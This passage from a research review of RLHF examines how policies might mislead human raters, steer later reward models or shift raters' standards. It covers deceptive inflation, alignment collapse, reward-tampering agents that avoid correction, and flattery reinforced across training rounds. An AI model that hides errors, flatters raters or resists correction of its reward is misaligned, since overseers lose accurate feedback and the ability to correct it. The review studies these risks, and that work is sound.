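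The theorem requires that the same states always produce the same observation. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who weigh expected values, with only random noise in their choices. Lang and colleagues regard this as optimistic, since real raters are probably less reliable. The result also covers DPO and reward models when people supply the labels. Fresh rating matters because the theorem assumes labels on every kind of behaviour. If the model that generated a fixed dataset never hid an error, none of the labels cover outputs with hidden errors. When people rate fresh outputs, they label such outputs as soon as the policy produces them.

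The raters in this model also have no memory. At the other extreme, a rater who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would make no error on average, and J_obs would equal J. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic, but it suggests that when raters learn a policy's tricks, they can remove some of the reward the policy gets from using them.

Scott Emmons, one of the paper's researchers, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the definition of deception deliberately ignores what goes on inside the agent. An agent can meet it through trial and error, without a model of the rater's mind. Filan worried that a policy could count as deceptive merely because it informs people less than an ideal policy would. Emmons replied that one could choose a less demanding standard of comparison, though the theorem would probably no longer hold. Filan also suggested that overjustification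 might be worth the harm it does to the present task, because it keeps people informed about what an agent is doing. That seems right for early versions of a system, when a developer still needs to find faults. The definition of overjustification counts that harm but leaves out the value of what the developer learns.

Lang and colleagues tested their two installation examples with simulated raters. The agent switched behaviour where the theory predicted, except in four settings of the logging example. When they then included the raters' beliefs in the learning algorithm, it produced the optimal policy in three of four cases in which standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no comparison can show how the rater values each case separately.

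*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater as estimating how strongly an output has certain features, such as correctness, because people do not really hold beliefs about entire sequences of computer states. This description covers a rater who can read every line of a proof but cannot tell whether it is valid. In the case of the robotic hand that only seemed to grasp a ball, a developer who knew what the rater believed could treat the approval as favouring grasping rather than the misleading pose. The proposal remains theoretical, and nobody has a complete list of the features that raters use.

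*RLHS* (2025) points out that even raters who see the whole interaction may still mispredict its consequences. For instance, they might approve advice that turns out badly a week later. Showing them more of the agent's work would not fix this, because the consequences have not happened yet when they rate it.

### Experiments with live raters

Few published experiments update a language model directly on live human ratings, mainly because of the cost. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a well-known form of online DPO in which a language model picks the better of two fresh outputs because human raters would be too expensive. Calandriello and colleagues likewise took their labels from a trained preference model.

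Earlier work on dialogue came closer. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning on feedback from its conversation partner, and grouped the data into batches to make learning from real people feasible. In *Learning from Real Users* (2015), crowdworkers held 500 dialogues with each system while it learned. In that study, however, the reward came from knowledge of the assigned task or from a network that predicted success, so a user the system had won over could not directly grant it.

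Other projects collected live ratings but applied them to the policy later or indirectly. Users of the chatbots in *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) voted on replies as they talked, and the researchers trained on the stored conversations afterwards. *Nano* (2022) asked people to rate a language model's own sentences and added the ratings to the training data of a second network, which steered later sentences. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had only 1,000 human-rated translations and supplemented them with 90,000 examples scored automatically.

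These projects mainly tried to make learning from people workable. Testing whether a policy influences its raters would require independent checks of correctness alongside the ratings. Wen and colleagues used such checks, but their policies trained against scorers instead of live raters. Companies with large rating operations could run the test, but outsiders have little data to examine. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The argument that live raters teach a policy to persuade therefore relies mostly on the math of the update and on experiments with substitutes for them.

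## Can outputs in one round change the reward model of the next?

In iterated RLHF, the reward model is frozen within each round, but the developer retrains it between rounds on labels for the latest policy's outputs. Those outputs therefore help determine how later versions of the policy are scored. This can happen even if no output misleads anyone, because a reward model learns only from the outputs that raters see.

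### The diagram across rounds

Everitt and colleagues draw this loop in their paper on safety frameworks. In their diagram of reward modelling, an agent in state S_i takes an action A_i, and people give feedback D_i, which may consist of comparisons, demonstrations or numerical ratings. The feedback and the reward are

$$D_i = G(S_1, A_1, \dots, S_i, A_i;\, \Theta^H), \qquad R_i = M(S_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1}).$$

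Here Θ^H stands for the person's preferences, G for the process that turns behaviour into feedback, and M for the reward model trained on all earlier feedback. An action can raise reward by leading to a state that the reward model scores highly, or by changing the feedback, which changes the reward model that scores later states.

For a language model, each step can stand for a whole round:

$$\text{outputs of round 1} \to \text{labels} \to \text{reward model of round 2} \to \text{scores in round 2}$$

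The outputs of round 2 can change the reward model's parameters for round 3 but, as in any round, not the parameters used to score them.

People's preferences affect the reward only through the feedback, so anything that distorts the labels also distorts later scores. Outputs can affect the labels by changing what a rater concludes or by determining what the rater sees. A perfectly reliable rater would prevent only the first effect. If the round 1 policy never writes a long legal argument, the next reward model cannot learn how to score one from that round's labels. The diagram has no arrow into Θ^H, so it assumes that outputs do not change what people prefer.

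Across rounds, the scorer's parameters pass the first two of the three tests. The third, whether training also credits the path, depends on how training treats future scorers.

### Optimizing the current reward function

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that judge their plans by the reward function in force when they choose. A standard agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), in which the parameters may change at every step. At step k, an agent that optimizes the current reward function instead maximises

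$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k).$$

The parameters Θ_k are already fixed when the agent acts, so it cannot gain by altering them. But they may change later, and the agent will then optimize a different reward function. The design has two versions, which handle this possibility differently.

One version of the agent considers later changes to its reward function when it plans. Such a change may lead it to undo its own work, so it has a reason to keep the function as it is. In the grid of rocks and diamonds described earlier, this agent avoids the user who would correct its mistaken values, and gathers rocks.

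The other version ignores later changes and plans as if all its future actions would serve the current function, so it has no reason to protect or alter that function. In the grid, it does not avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. This result assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the world and that rewards depend only on the world's state.

Ordinary iterated training resembles the version that ignores later changes. In each round, the developer maximises the current reward model's scores, minus the KL penalty, as if no other reward model would follow. This objective doesn't favour outputs that would protect the reward model from retraining or steer its successor, which makes this version safer for a developer who expects to correct the reward model.

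The resemblance is limited to incentives. An agent with no incentive to influence its next reward function may still influence it by accident. In iterated training, some influence is unavoidable because the policy generates the outputs that raters label.

### The steering term

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) work out what a policy update would contain if it accounted for the policy's influence on the next reward model. They model the process as a Stackelberg game, in which the leader (the policy, with parameters θ) moves first and the follower (the reward model) responds. The reward model's parameters, φ*(θ), are the best fit to labels on that policy's outputs.

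Let J(θ, φ) be the policy's average score under a reward model with parameters φ, minus the KL penalty. If the reward model responds to the policy, the policy's full objective is F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)). The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{standard term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

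The standard term is the ordinary policy gradient, with the reward model held fixed. The steering term is the policy's effect on the next reward model's parameters multiplied by those parameters' effect on the policy's score.

The same sum can be written as a reward for each output. Let I(y) be the shift in the fitted parameters when output y gets slightly more weight in the reward model's training data. Let ḡ be the average gradient of the policy's scores with respect to those parameters. The full gradient is then an ordinary policy gradient on the effective reward

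$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(y) \rangle.$$

The added term is positive when training on y would make the next reward model more generous to the policy's outputs as a whole.

A simpler approximation asks only how training on y would change the score of y itself. If the reward model learns by squared error from a numerical label U(y), this effect is proportional to

$$\big(U(y) - r(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\|^2.$$

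The steering term is negative for an output that the reward model overrates, because a label on that output will lower its score, and positive for one that it underrates. When labels are accurate, the term therefore discourages the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

Ordinary training omits the term. Gauthier and colleagues say this can lead to "alignment collapse", in which the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates, the developer retrains the reward model on those outputs, and repeating the cycle moves the policy away from what people want. They say that retraining reinforces the errors, although an accurate label on an overrated output should correct the error. Their appendix gives a more modest account, in which the correction does happen, but only after the policy has moved on to other outputs that the reward model misjudges.

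They also prove a case in which retraining cannot fix the problem. The reward model is linear, so an output's score is a weighted sum of its features, and each round's policy responds to it optimally. All the outputs then lie along a single line, in the direction the first reward model favoured. Labels on them carry no information about other directions, so retraining can only scale all the weights by the same factor. Under the theorem's assumptions, the policy settles past the best point on that line and never finds better outputs elsewhere.

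### Two rounds in numbers

A small invented example shows both terms at work. A policy gives three kinds of answer: plain ones, sound ones written with some confidence, and bluffs written with great confidence. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model detects only confidence, which is 0, 1 and 2 respectively, and its score is φ times the confidence. Raters label every answer with its true value, and the developer chooses φ by least squares:

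$$\phi = \frac{\sum \text{share} \times \text{confidence} \times \text{label}}{\sum \text{share} \times \text{confidence}^2} = \frac{0.4 - 0.2}{0.4 + 0.4} = 0.25.$$

In this model the steering term is 0.75 × confidence × (label − score). The factor 0.75 is the average confidence, 0.6, divided by the average squared confidence, 0.8.

| Answer | Initial share | True value | Score | Steering term | Effective reward |
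|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | 40% | 1 | 0.25 | +0.56 | 0.81 |
| Bluff | 10% | −1 | 0.50 | −2.25 | −1.75 |

Bluffs have the highest score but the lowest effective reward, and an ordinary policy trains on the score. With a KL penalty of 0.5, the formula for the best policy multiplies the probability of a sound answer by e^0.5 and that of a bluff by e, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

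The developer now collects labels on the new outputs. With more bluffs in the data, the least-squares estimate of φ falls to 0.066. Round 2 can either start from the round 1 policy, which also becomes the new reference policy, or restart from the initial policy.

| Policy | Plain | Sound | Bluff | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.30 |
| After round 1 | 35% | 46% | 19% | 0.27 |
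| After round 2, continuing | 31% | 47% | 22% | 0.25 |
| After round 2, restarting | 46% | 42% | 12% | 0.30 |

The outputs of round 1 have improved the reward model because the bluffs exposed part of its error. The continuing policy still gets worse because it keeps the bluffs it has already learned and the new scores still slightly favour bluffing. The restarted policy is trained with the same improved reward model but starts without the learned bluffs. After two rounds, it is only about as good as the initial policy.

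If the policy continues in this way, the process stalls when sound answers are twice as common as bluffs. At that ratio the best-fitting φ is 0, so every answer gets the same score and training has nothing to reinforce. More labels of the same kind would not help, because the reward model cannot distinguish a sound answer from a bluff.

The benefit of the steering term depends on the labels. Suppose bluffs impress the raters enough to get a label of 3. The fit rises to φ = 1.25 and a bluff scores 2.5. Its steering term is now +0.75, because its label is higher than its score, while the term for sound answers is −0.19. An update that included the steering term would favour bluffs more than ordinary training does. The term rewards outputs for raising the next reward model's scores, even if they got their labels by persuading the raters rather than by being sound.

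### The remedy and its evidence

Gauthier and colleagues propose restoring the missing term, a method they call foresighted policy optimization. Computing this term exactly requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with a row for every parameter of the reward model, which is impractical for a large network. Their "relaxed" version uses the simpler approximation above but still requires the true value or preference. A "lookahead" version estimates the term from two successive reward models. It treats a drop in an answer's score after the latest retraining as a sign that the answer was overrated.

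In a simulation, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units. The ordinary policy approached the best point but then drifted away, while the relaxed version reached it. In the ordinary procedure, without any steering term, widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated this drift, as did keeping every past example in the reward model's training data. Enlarging the reward model's store of recent examples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help.

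These results suggest that the collapse depends heavily on the reward model being too small or forgetting its earlier labels. The missing steering term makes the collapse possible, but a developer can often prevent it with more familiar methods.

The language-model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 steps. At each step the policy wrote eight short answers, the method selected one, and the policy trained to imitate it. A frozen copy of the same model provided the preferences, which favoured the answer that was more predictable under that model. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

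The relaxed version beat ordinary training by 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The lookahead version won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. The larger margin is hard to interpret because the relaxed version queried the source of the preferences when selecting answers and ordinary training did not. Some of the gain may also reflect caution. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, the relaxed policy said it could not provide that information, while the ordinary policy gave a false figure.

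The lookahead comparison is fairer, but the advantage it shows is small and comes from one training run per method. The experiment also did not compare the trained policies with the original model, so it does not show that ordinary training made the language model worse. It is better evidence that the correction is feasible than that alignment collapse is common in practice.

The derivation also has a gap, because it assumes that the reward model's loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards from it in every direction. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 moments in their simulation and found it false each time. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one computed with the full matrix.

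### Four rounds with a simulated rater

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the ordinary procedure, without a steering term, for four rounds. Their policy was Pythia-410M, a small open language model, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters. In each round, this larger model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model from the same starting point and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most set-ups with eight random seeds and one with four.

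Over-optimization within a round was less severe in later rounds. The first-round policy's true score, as measured by the simulated rater, fell below zero at a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the initial model kept positive scores at that distance under every method of combining the data. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimization remained in every set-up.

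The researchers compared three ways of using the accumulated labels:

- Training on all labels collected so far gave the best results.
- Drawing a sample from every round, so that the dataset stayed the same size, did slightly better than using only the latest labels.
- Using only the latest labels did worst of the three, though it still improved greatly on a single round.

By the fourth round, training on all the labels used four times as much data as the other methods. Since the fixed-size sample was only slightly better than the latest labels alone, most of the advantage probably came from the amount of data, not the variety of policies that produced it. Averaging the reward models from different rounds helped little with the smaller models. With the larger models, using the average or the lowest of the reward models' scores worked almost as well as training on all the labels.

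Results also depended on which parameters the policy started from in each round. Restarting from the initial model was the most robust option. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover, and their average true scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of the last round's starting and finishing parameters led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

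Restarting erases what the policy learned in earlier rounds, but the reward model is still trained on outputs from earlier policies. Those outputs can therefore still affect later scores through the labels they receive. Restarting also means that each policy must relearn whatever was good in the last one.

These results agree with those of Gauthier and colleagues more than the term "alignment collapse" suggests. Both studies found that ordinary iterated training works much better when the reward model learns from all past labels, and both found serious problems when each round continues training the previous round's policy under weaker conditions. Neither supports the idea that retraining always cures over-optimization or always makes it worse.

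No general theorem settles the matter. Wolf and colleagues draw on the theory of performative prediction, which studies models that alter the data they later learn from. In this theory, a reward model is stable if training a policy against it and then refitting it on that policy's outputs returns the same reward model. Repeated refitting is guaranteed to converge quickly to a stable reward model only under certain conditions. One is that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the outputs, which PPO does not guarantee. A stable reward model can also be a bad one, as in the numerical example, where the reward model becomes stable when it scores every answer 0.

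The simulated rater's judgments are correct by definition, like those of the gold models described earlier, so no output can cause it to make a mistake. The experiment therefore measures how a policy affects its next reward model through the examples it supplies, and provides no evidence about human raters. The same is true of the experiments by Gauthier and colleagues.

### When training credits the steering

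An ordinary pipeline drops the steering term, but other parts of the training process can bring it back. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can improve their performance by changing the data they receive later. They say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance, and hidden if the learning algorithm gives the learner no tendency to acquire it. Changing the algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even if the performance measure stays the same.

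One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so always cooperating earns more per step (0) than always defecting (−0.5). A learner that counts only its immediate reward should defect, and simple learners of this kind did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but selection favoured learners whose earlier cooperation was now increasing their reward.

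Running many complete preference-training pipelines and keeping the best one could select for steering in the same way. If the developer ranks each policy by the score from its own pipeline's reward model, a pipeline has an advantage when its early outputs happened to produce a reward model that tends to give higher scores.

A second mechanism sometimes led the agents to cooperate even when selection was based on a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. They tested this with a Q-learning agent that counted only immediate reward, with no selection among learners. The agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although this required specially chosen starting conditions.

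Something similar can happen when a policy continues from one round to the next. If it flatters raters in round 1 and they reward the flattery, the round 2 reward model will score flattery higher. The policy still flatters in round 2, so its outputs score higher and training strengthens the habit, even though no update credited the round 1 outputs for changing the reward model. A restarted policy begins with only as much flattery as the initial model had, which slows this process but does not stop it, since training with the new reward model can produce the habit again.

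A habit in the model's outputs benefits indirectly from changing the next reward model only if the change raises that habit's later scores relative to other outputs. If an output made the next reward model score every answer higher by the same amount, the next round's training would not favour any answer over another. Selection between pipelines could still favour that output, because its pipeline would have higher scores overall.

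Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of one learner's actions went to another. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had sped up changes in users' interests. The researchers think it failed because the copies had drifted too far apart for one learner to suit them all. The equivalent in preference training would be to train each policy against a reward model fitted to a different policy's outputs. The recommender result suggests that this would work poorly once the policies had diverged, because each reward model would be scoring outputs unlike those it had learned from.

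## Can outputs change the standards raters bring to later items?

An answer that misleads a rater distorts one label, but a change in the rater's standards can distort the labels on many unrelated outputs. A developer can try to tell which has happened by asking the rater to judge an old, unrelated pair again. The verdict should stay the same if a false answer merely fooled the rater, but it may change if the rater's standards have changed.

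It is harder to tell whether the rater's own preferences have changed. Suppose someone who used to prefer short answers starts rating long ones higher after months of rating a wordy model. The rater may have come to enjoy the detail, or may have decided that the employer expects length. The labels look the same either way, but in the second case they no longer match what the rater prefers.

### The added path and its credit

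A lasting change in standards adds this path to the diagram:

$$\text{output} \to \text{standards} \to \text{later judgements} \to \text{later labels} \to \text{later reward}$$

The first arrow needs evidence about people. The others hold whenever the same person keeps rating and the developer keeps training on the labels.

Most updates don't credit this path, because each output's reward comes only from its own rating or score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how a longer view changes the incentive. They write θ for everything about a person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the person rates each step as it happens, the total reward over H steps is

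$$R(e_1;\theta_1) + R(e_2;\theta_2) + \dots + R(e_H;\theta_H),$$

where e stands for what happens at a step (the situation, the system's action and its result) and θ can change from one step to the next.

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He first rates them −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates the same content +100. His ratings total −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that adds up ratings over three or more steps therefore gains by converting Bob, while one that counts only the first step does not.

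Counting reward one step at a time doesn't remove every such incentive. If Bob gives his rating only after the content has converted him, a single step earns +100. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF for language models resembles this case, because raters judge outputs in retrospect. For example, a short answer might include an argument that good replies are short. If the argument persuades the rater, the update reinforces the answer for its effect on its own rating, and any effect on the rater's later work is a by-product. A long conversation that a person rates only at the end gives more opportunity for this kind of influence, because training can credit early turns for shaping the standards the person applies.

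Outputs can change raters in ways that affect later training, even if those outputs get no credit for the change. A similar effect can occur through a retrained reward model. If flattery makes raters like flattery more, training on their later ratings will reinforce it in a policy that still flatters.

### The virtual dog

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether a learner's past behaviour affects how people rate its next action. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told the workers that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

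After every step, the worker used a slider to give feedback from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward). In the first two runs, the dog behaved as its description suggested. In the third run, every dog took the "alright" route. The table shows how workers rated the first step of that run.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
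| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog perform badly tended to praise the same step that everyone else tended to criticize, which shows that people reward improvement. Ratings did not differ reliably between those who had seen an alright performance and those who had seen a good one, so the result does not establish that ratings track finer differences in earlier performance.

This is a contrast effect, in which people judge an action against what they have come to expect. It shows that feedback depends on past behaviour, but not that the dog manipulated anyone. The researchers programmed every step in advance, so the dog could not learn to exploit people. The workers may also have praised improvement deliberately, since that is a sensible way to teach.

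MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the learner's usual behaviour:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

Q is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected future reward from following the current policy π. As the learner adopts a good action, V rises to equal Q and the advantage, Q − V, falls to zero, so the trainer praises the action less even though the trainer still wants the same thing.

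An algorithm that maximizes total praise for improvement can go wrong, because a dog that repeatedly lapses and recovers might earn praise for every recovery. Comparisons between two outputs of the same policy are less vulnerable, because if higher expectations lower the rater's opinion of both equally, the preference between them stays the same.

### Standards that follow what people see

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a change closer to language-model rating. Nine practitioners wrote criteria for checking how well GPT-3.5-Turbo picked out well-known entities from tweets, and they graded examples of its answers. Five reinterpreted their criteria to fit what the model produced. Two of them at first rejected any answer containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often the answers broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper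 nouns.

The model had not learned to loosen the rule, and the practitioners may simply have worked out what the task needed. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people revised their criteria after reading outputs, and it raises the same doubt about how much their criteria had really shifted and how much they were responding to those particular outputs.

Controlled experiments give stronger evidence that an AI system can change people's later judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad. People gave their own answer first, then saw an AI system's answer, which was "more sad" about 65% of the time. Their first answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time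 before the interaction and 56.3% during it, reaching 61.4% in the last of six blocks.

These people answered before they saw the AI's verdict on that group of faces, so they could not have been copying it. Another 50 people, who saw less biased verdicts from other humans, showed no reliable change.

In a second experiment, people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, before and after looking at AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. The white man's share of choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

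These experiments are good evidence for the first step in the path, though neither involved preference training. The AI in the face task gave its own verdict on the question, so the closest parallel is a rater who sees suggested labels. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effects last. They also found that an accurate algorithm made people's own judgements more accurate in a task about moving dots, so influence over a rater's standards can improve the labels as well as distort them.

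### Changes that outputs did not cause

Instructions can also change how people express preferences. In Hatgis-Kessell's study of deliberate influence, everyone learned the same scoring rules for a delivery game, so they all had the same goal. The researchers then taught some people to compare routes by the points collected along the way and others to compare them by the quality of the decisions. Each group's choices moved towards the rule it had learned, although each condition had only ten people. In a follow-up with a new game, only the points rule carried over, perhaps because the decision rule was more tiring to apply. In a larger experiment, with about 40 people per condition, displaying the relevant numbers shifted choices even though nobody told people to use them.

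People also behave differently when they know they are training a system. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. People who believed their choices would train an AI changed their behaviour to teach it fairness, even when they would not benefit. They kept this up in a second session after learning the training had ended. Government Technology reports that the first session lasted about five minutes and the second came two or three days later.

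Two later studies refine this result. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) found that people training an AI rejected unfair offers even when accepting would have earned them more, both immediately and later. In *Opting In?* (2026), by the same researchers, only people who read the details of how the AI would use their data behaved differently, and most chose not to read them. Those who read them may have differed from the others to begin with.

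In all three studies, people's knowledge of the task caused the effect. Because the effect persisted, raters in preference training might also carry a habit from one project to the next, and a developer could mistake that habit for an effect of the new policy.

Working conditions are another possible cause. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under sustained strain, for example from distressing material, may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. In one of its illustrations, strain affects a fifth of the labels and makes the comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those labels. That answer's overall win rate then rises from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.12 in learned reward.

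Optimization can enlarge such a gap. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by e^1.2, or about 3.3. If the two answers were the only options and started out equally likely, the probability of the comforting one would rise from 50% to 77%.

Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift, because the shift affects the average. Shared conditions also make the average less certain. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their responses have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These inputs are assumptions, and according to the paper, nobody has measured the effect in real RLHF systems. The paper makes a reasonable case for an audit but doesn't estimate the size of the problem.

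### A model in which preferences follow the generator

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, examine what happens if people gradually come to like whatever a model produces. In each round, a generator offers several candidates, a simulated user picks one, and the generator trains on the picks. A vector w describes which features the user likes. After each round it moves towards the average features of the generator's new outputs, written φ̄:

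$$w_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,w_t + \alpha\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}.$$

The rate α controls how quickly preferences move. The rule assumes that familiarity increases liking, so it leaves out boredom and backlash.

An invented example shows the effect of this assumption. A generator produces style A 60% of the time and style B 40% of the time, and the user likes both equally. If the user's preferences never change, neither style gains. If α is 0.5 and the user chooses sharply among many candidates, the share of A is still 60% after one round but reaches 71% after two and 90% after three. The generator is trained only to imitate the outputs the user picks, so A gains share without being rewarded for changing the user's preferences.

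Wei and colleagues prove that when the generator trains only on its own selected outputs, any option with a large enough initial advantage takes over. If each round also includes enough data from a fixed outside source, the system settles into the same equilibrium from any starting point. The proof requires generated outputs to make up less than a sixth of the training data, even if users are almost indifferent. With choices as sharp as those in the main experiments, the limit is roughly one part in ten billion.

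The experiments suggest that this limit is far too strict. An image generator trained on 10% generated and 90% outside data kept a nearly even mix of ten classes. With no outside data, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. But the simulated user preferred aeroplanes from the start and α was only 0.01, so a user with fixed preferences would probably have produced much the same result. The experiment shows the effect of repeated selection but provides no evidence about how real people's preferences change.

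### Measuring drift and finding its cause

Raters' accuracy can drift even when no policy is involved. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who each classified 200 images. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but one person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another person's accuracy fell in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose these people because their accuracy drifted, so the cases don't show how common drift is.

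Hidden repeats can help separate drift from ordinary inconsistency. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), annotators labelled uses of a rhetorical device in research papers, including whether they found them annoying. Of 80 repeated items, one annotator gave the same label both times on 61 and another on 67. The first changed a label to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which suggests the changes had no clear direction. The second used "annoying" for 5.6% of recent items in one batch and 10.0% in the next, on a different day, but the rate was flat within each batch.

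*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) recommends that annotators relabel a small fixed set at the start of every batch. It warns that agreement over a whole project can look high even when the last batches are badly degraded.

Repeated ratings of fixed items can show that standards have changed, but finding the cause requires a comparison. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how a person's evaluations would have developed without the system. To estimate a policy's influence, researchers would need to randomly assign raters to label either its outputs or another model's, with the same prompts, instructions, pay and schedule. Both groups would also judge the same hidden anchor pairs, taken from neither model, before and after the main work. Some raters would switch models halfway through. If the outputs cause the drift in standards,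 its direction should change after the switch.

Suppose flattering answers win 50% of anchor comparisons in both groups at the start. Later they win 58% among the policy's raters and 55% among the other model's raters. Time, fatigue or shared instructions could explain the 5-point rise common to both groups, and the difference between the models could explain the other 3 points. Both models may also have contributed to the common rise, which a third group that rates only human-written answers would help detect. Some anchors should have answers that researchers can check, because a rater whose standards have changed may have become more accurate.

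If all judgements were independent, such a study would need about 8,700 anchor judgements per group, both before and after, to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level. Using the same items and raters each time could reduce that number, while habits shared within a group would increase it. Repeated anchors may also understate drift if raters remember their earlier verdicts. One of the practitioners who relaxed the proper-noun rule twice gave a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

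## Does the benefit of online training depend on reaching the raters?

Training on fixed data prevents a policy from influencing its raters, but the data go out of date as the policy changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the main limitation of standard DPO. A different or older model wrote the stored pairs, and after enough training the policy's text looks nothing like them, so the labels cover outputs that the policy no longer produces. Online training avoids this problem and usually gives better results. If the improvement required people to judge the policy's latest outputs, developers could get that improvement only by giving the policy a way to influence those people.

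The word "online" covers two separate changes. The policy generates fresh outputs during training, and either people or a scorer fitted to labels that people gave long before assesses them. The policy can influence the raters only if they judge these fresh outputs themselves.

Researchers often group human raters and reward models together. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes online methods as needing frequent feedback from a human annotator or a reward model. Zhao and colleagues list rewards, preference judgements, written rules, tests and verifiers as sources of feedback on fresh outputs. Some online experiments involve no human raters. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), one language model labels the fresh pairs and another grades the trained policy.

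### Fresh outputs with a frozen scorer

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared offline and online training with the same human labels and the same IPO loss. The offline policy learned from stored pairs of responses, while the online policy learned from pairs it had just written, ranked by a preference model. The preference model was trained on the same stored labels, so the online policy had no extra information about what people wanted.

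On four public datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat, online training still reached a higher peak win rate and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Offline training even had a slight advantage in the comparison, because the researchers tried many settings for it and only one for online training.

Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. The stored outputs' narrower coverage and lower quality did not account for it, and it persisted with a different type of loss and with larger policies. Offline training made policies better at recognising the preferred output in a stored pair but worse at writing outputs themselves. The change that helped was building the offline dataset from outputs close to those of the starting policy, which imitates the first stage of online training. The models were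 already behind the best of their time, so these experiments are now mainly of historical interest.

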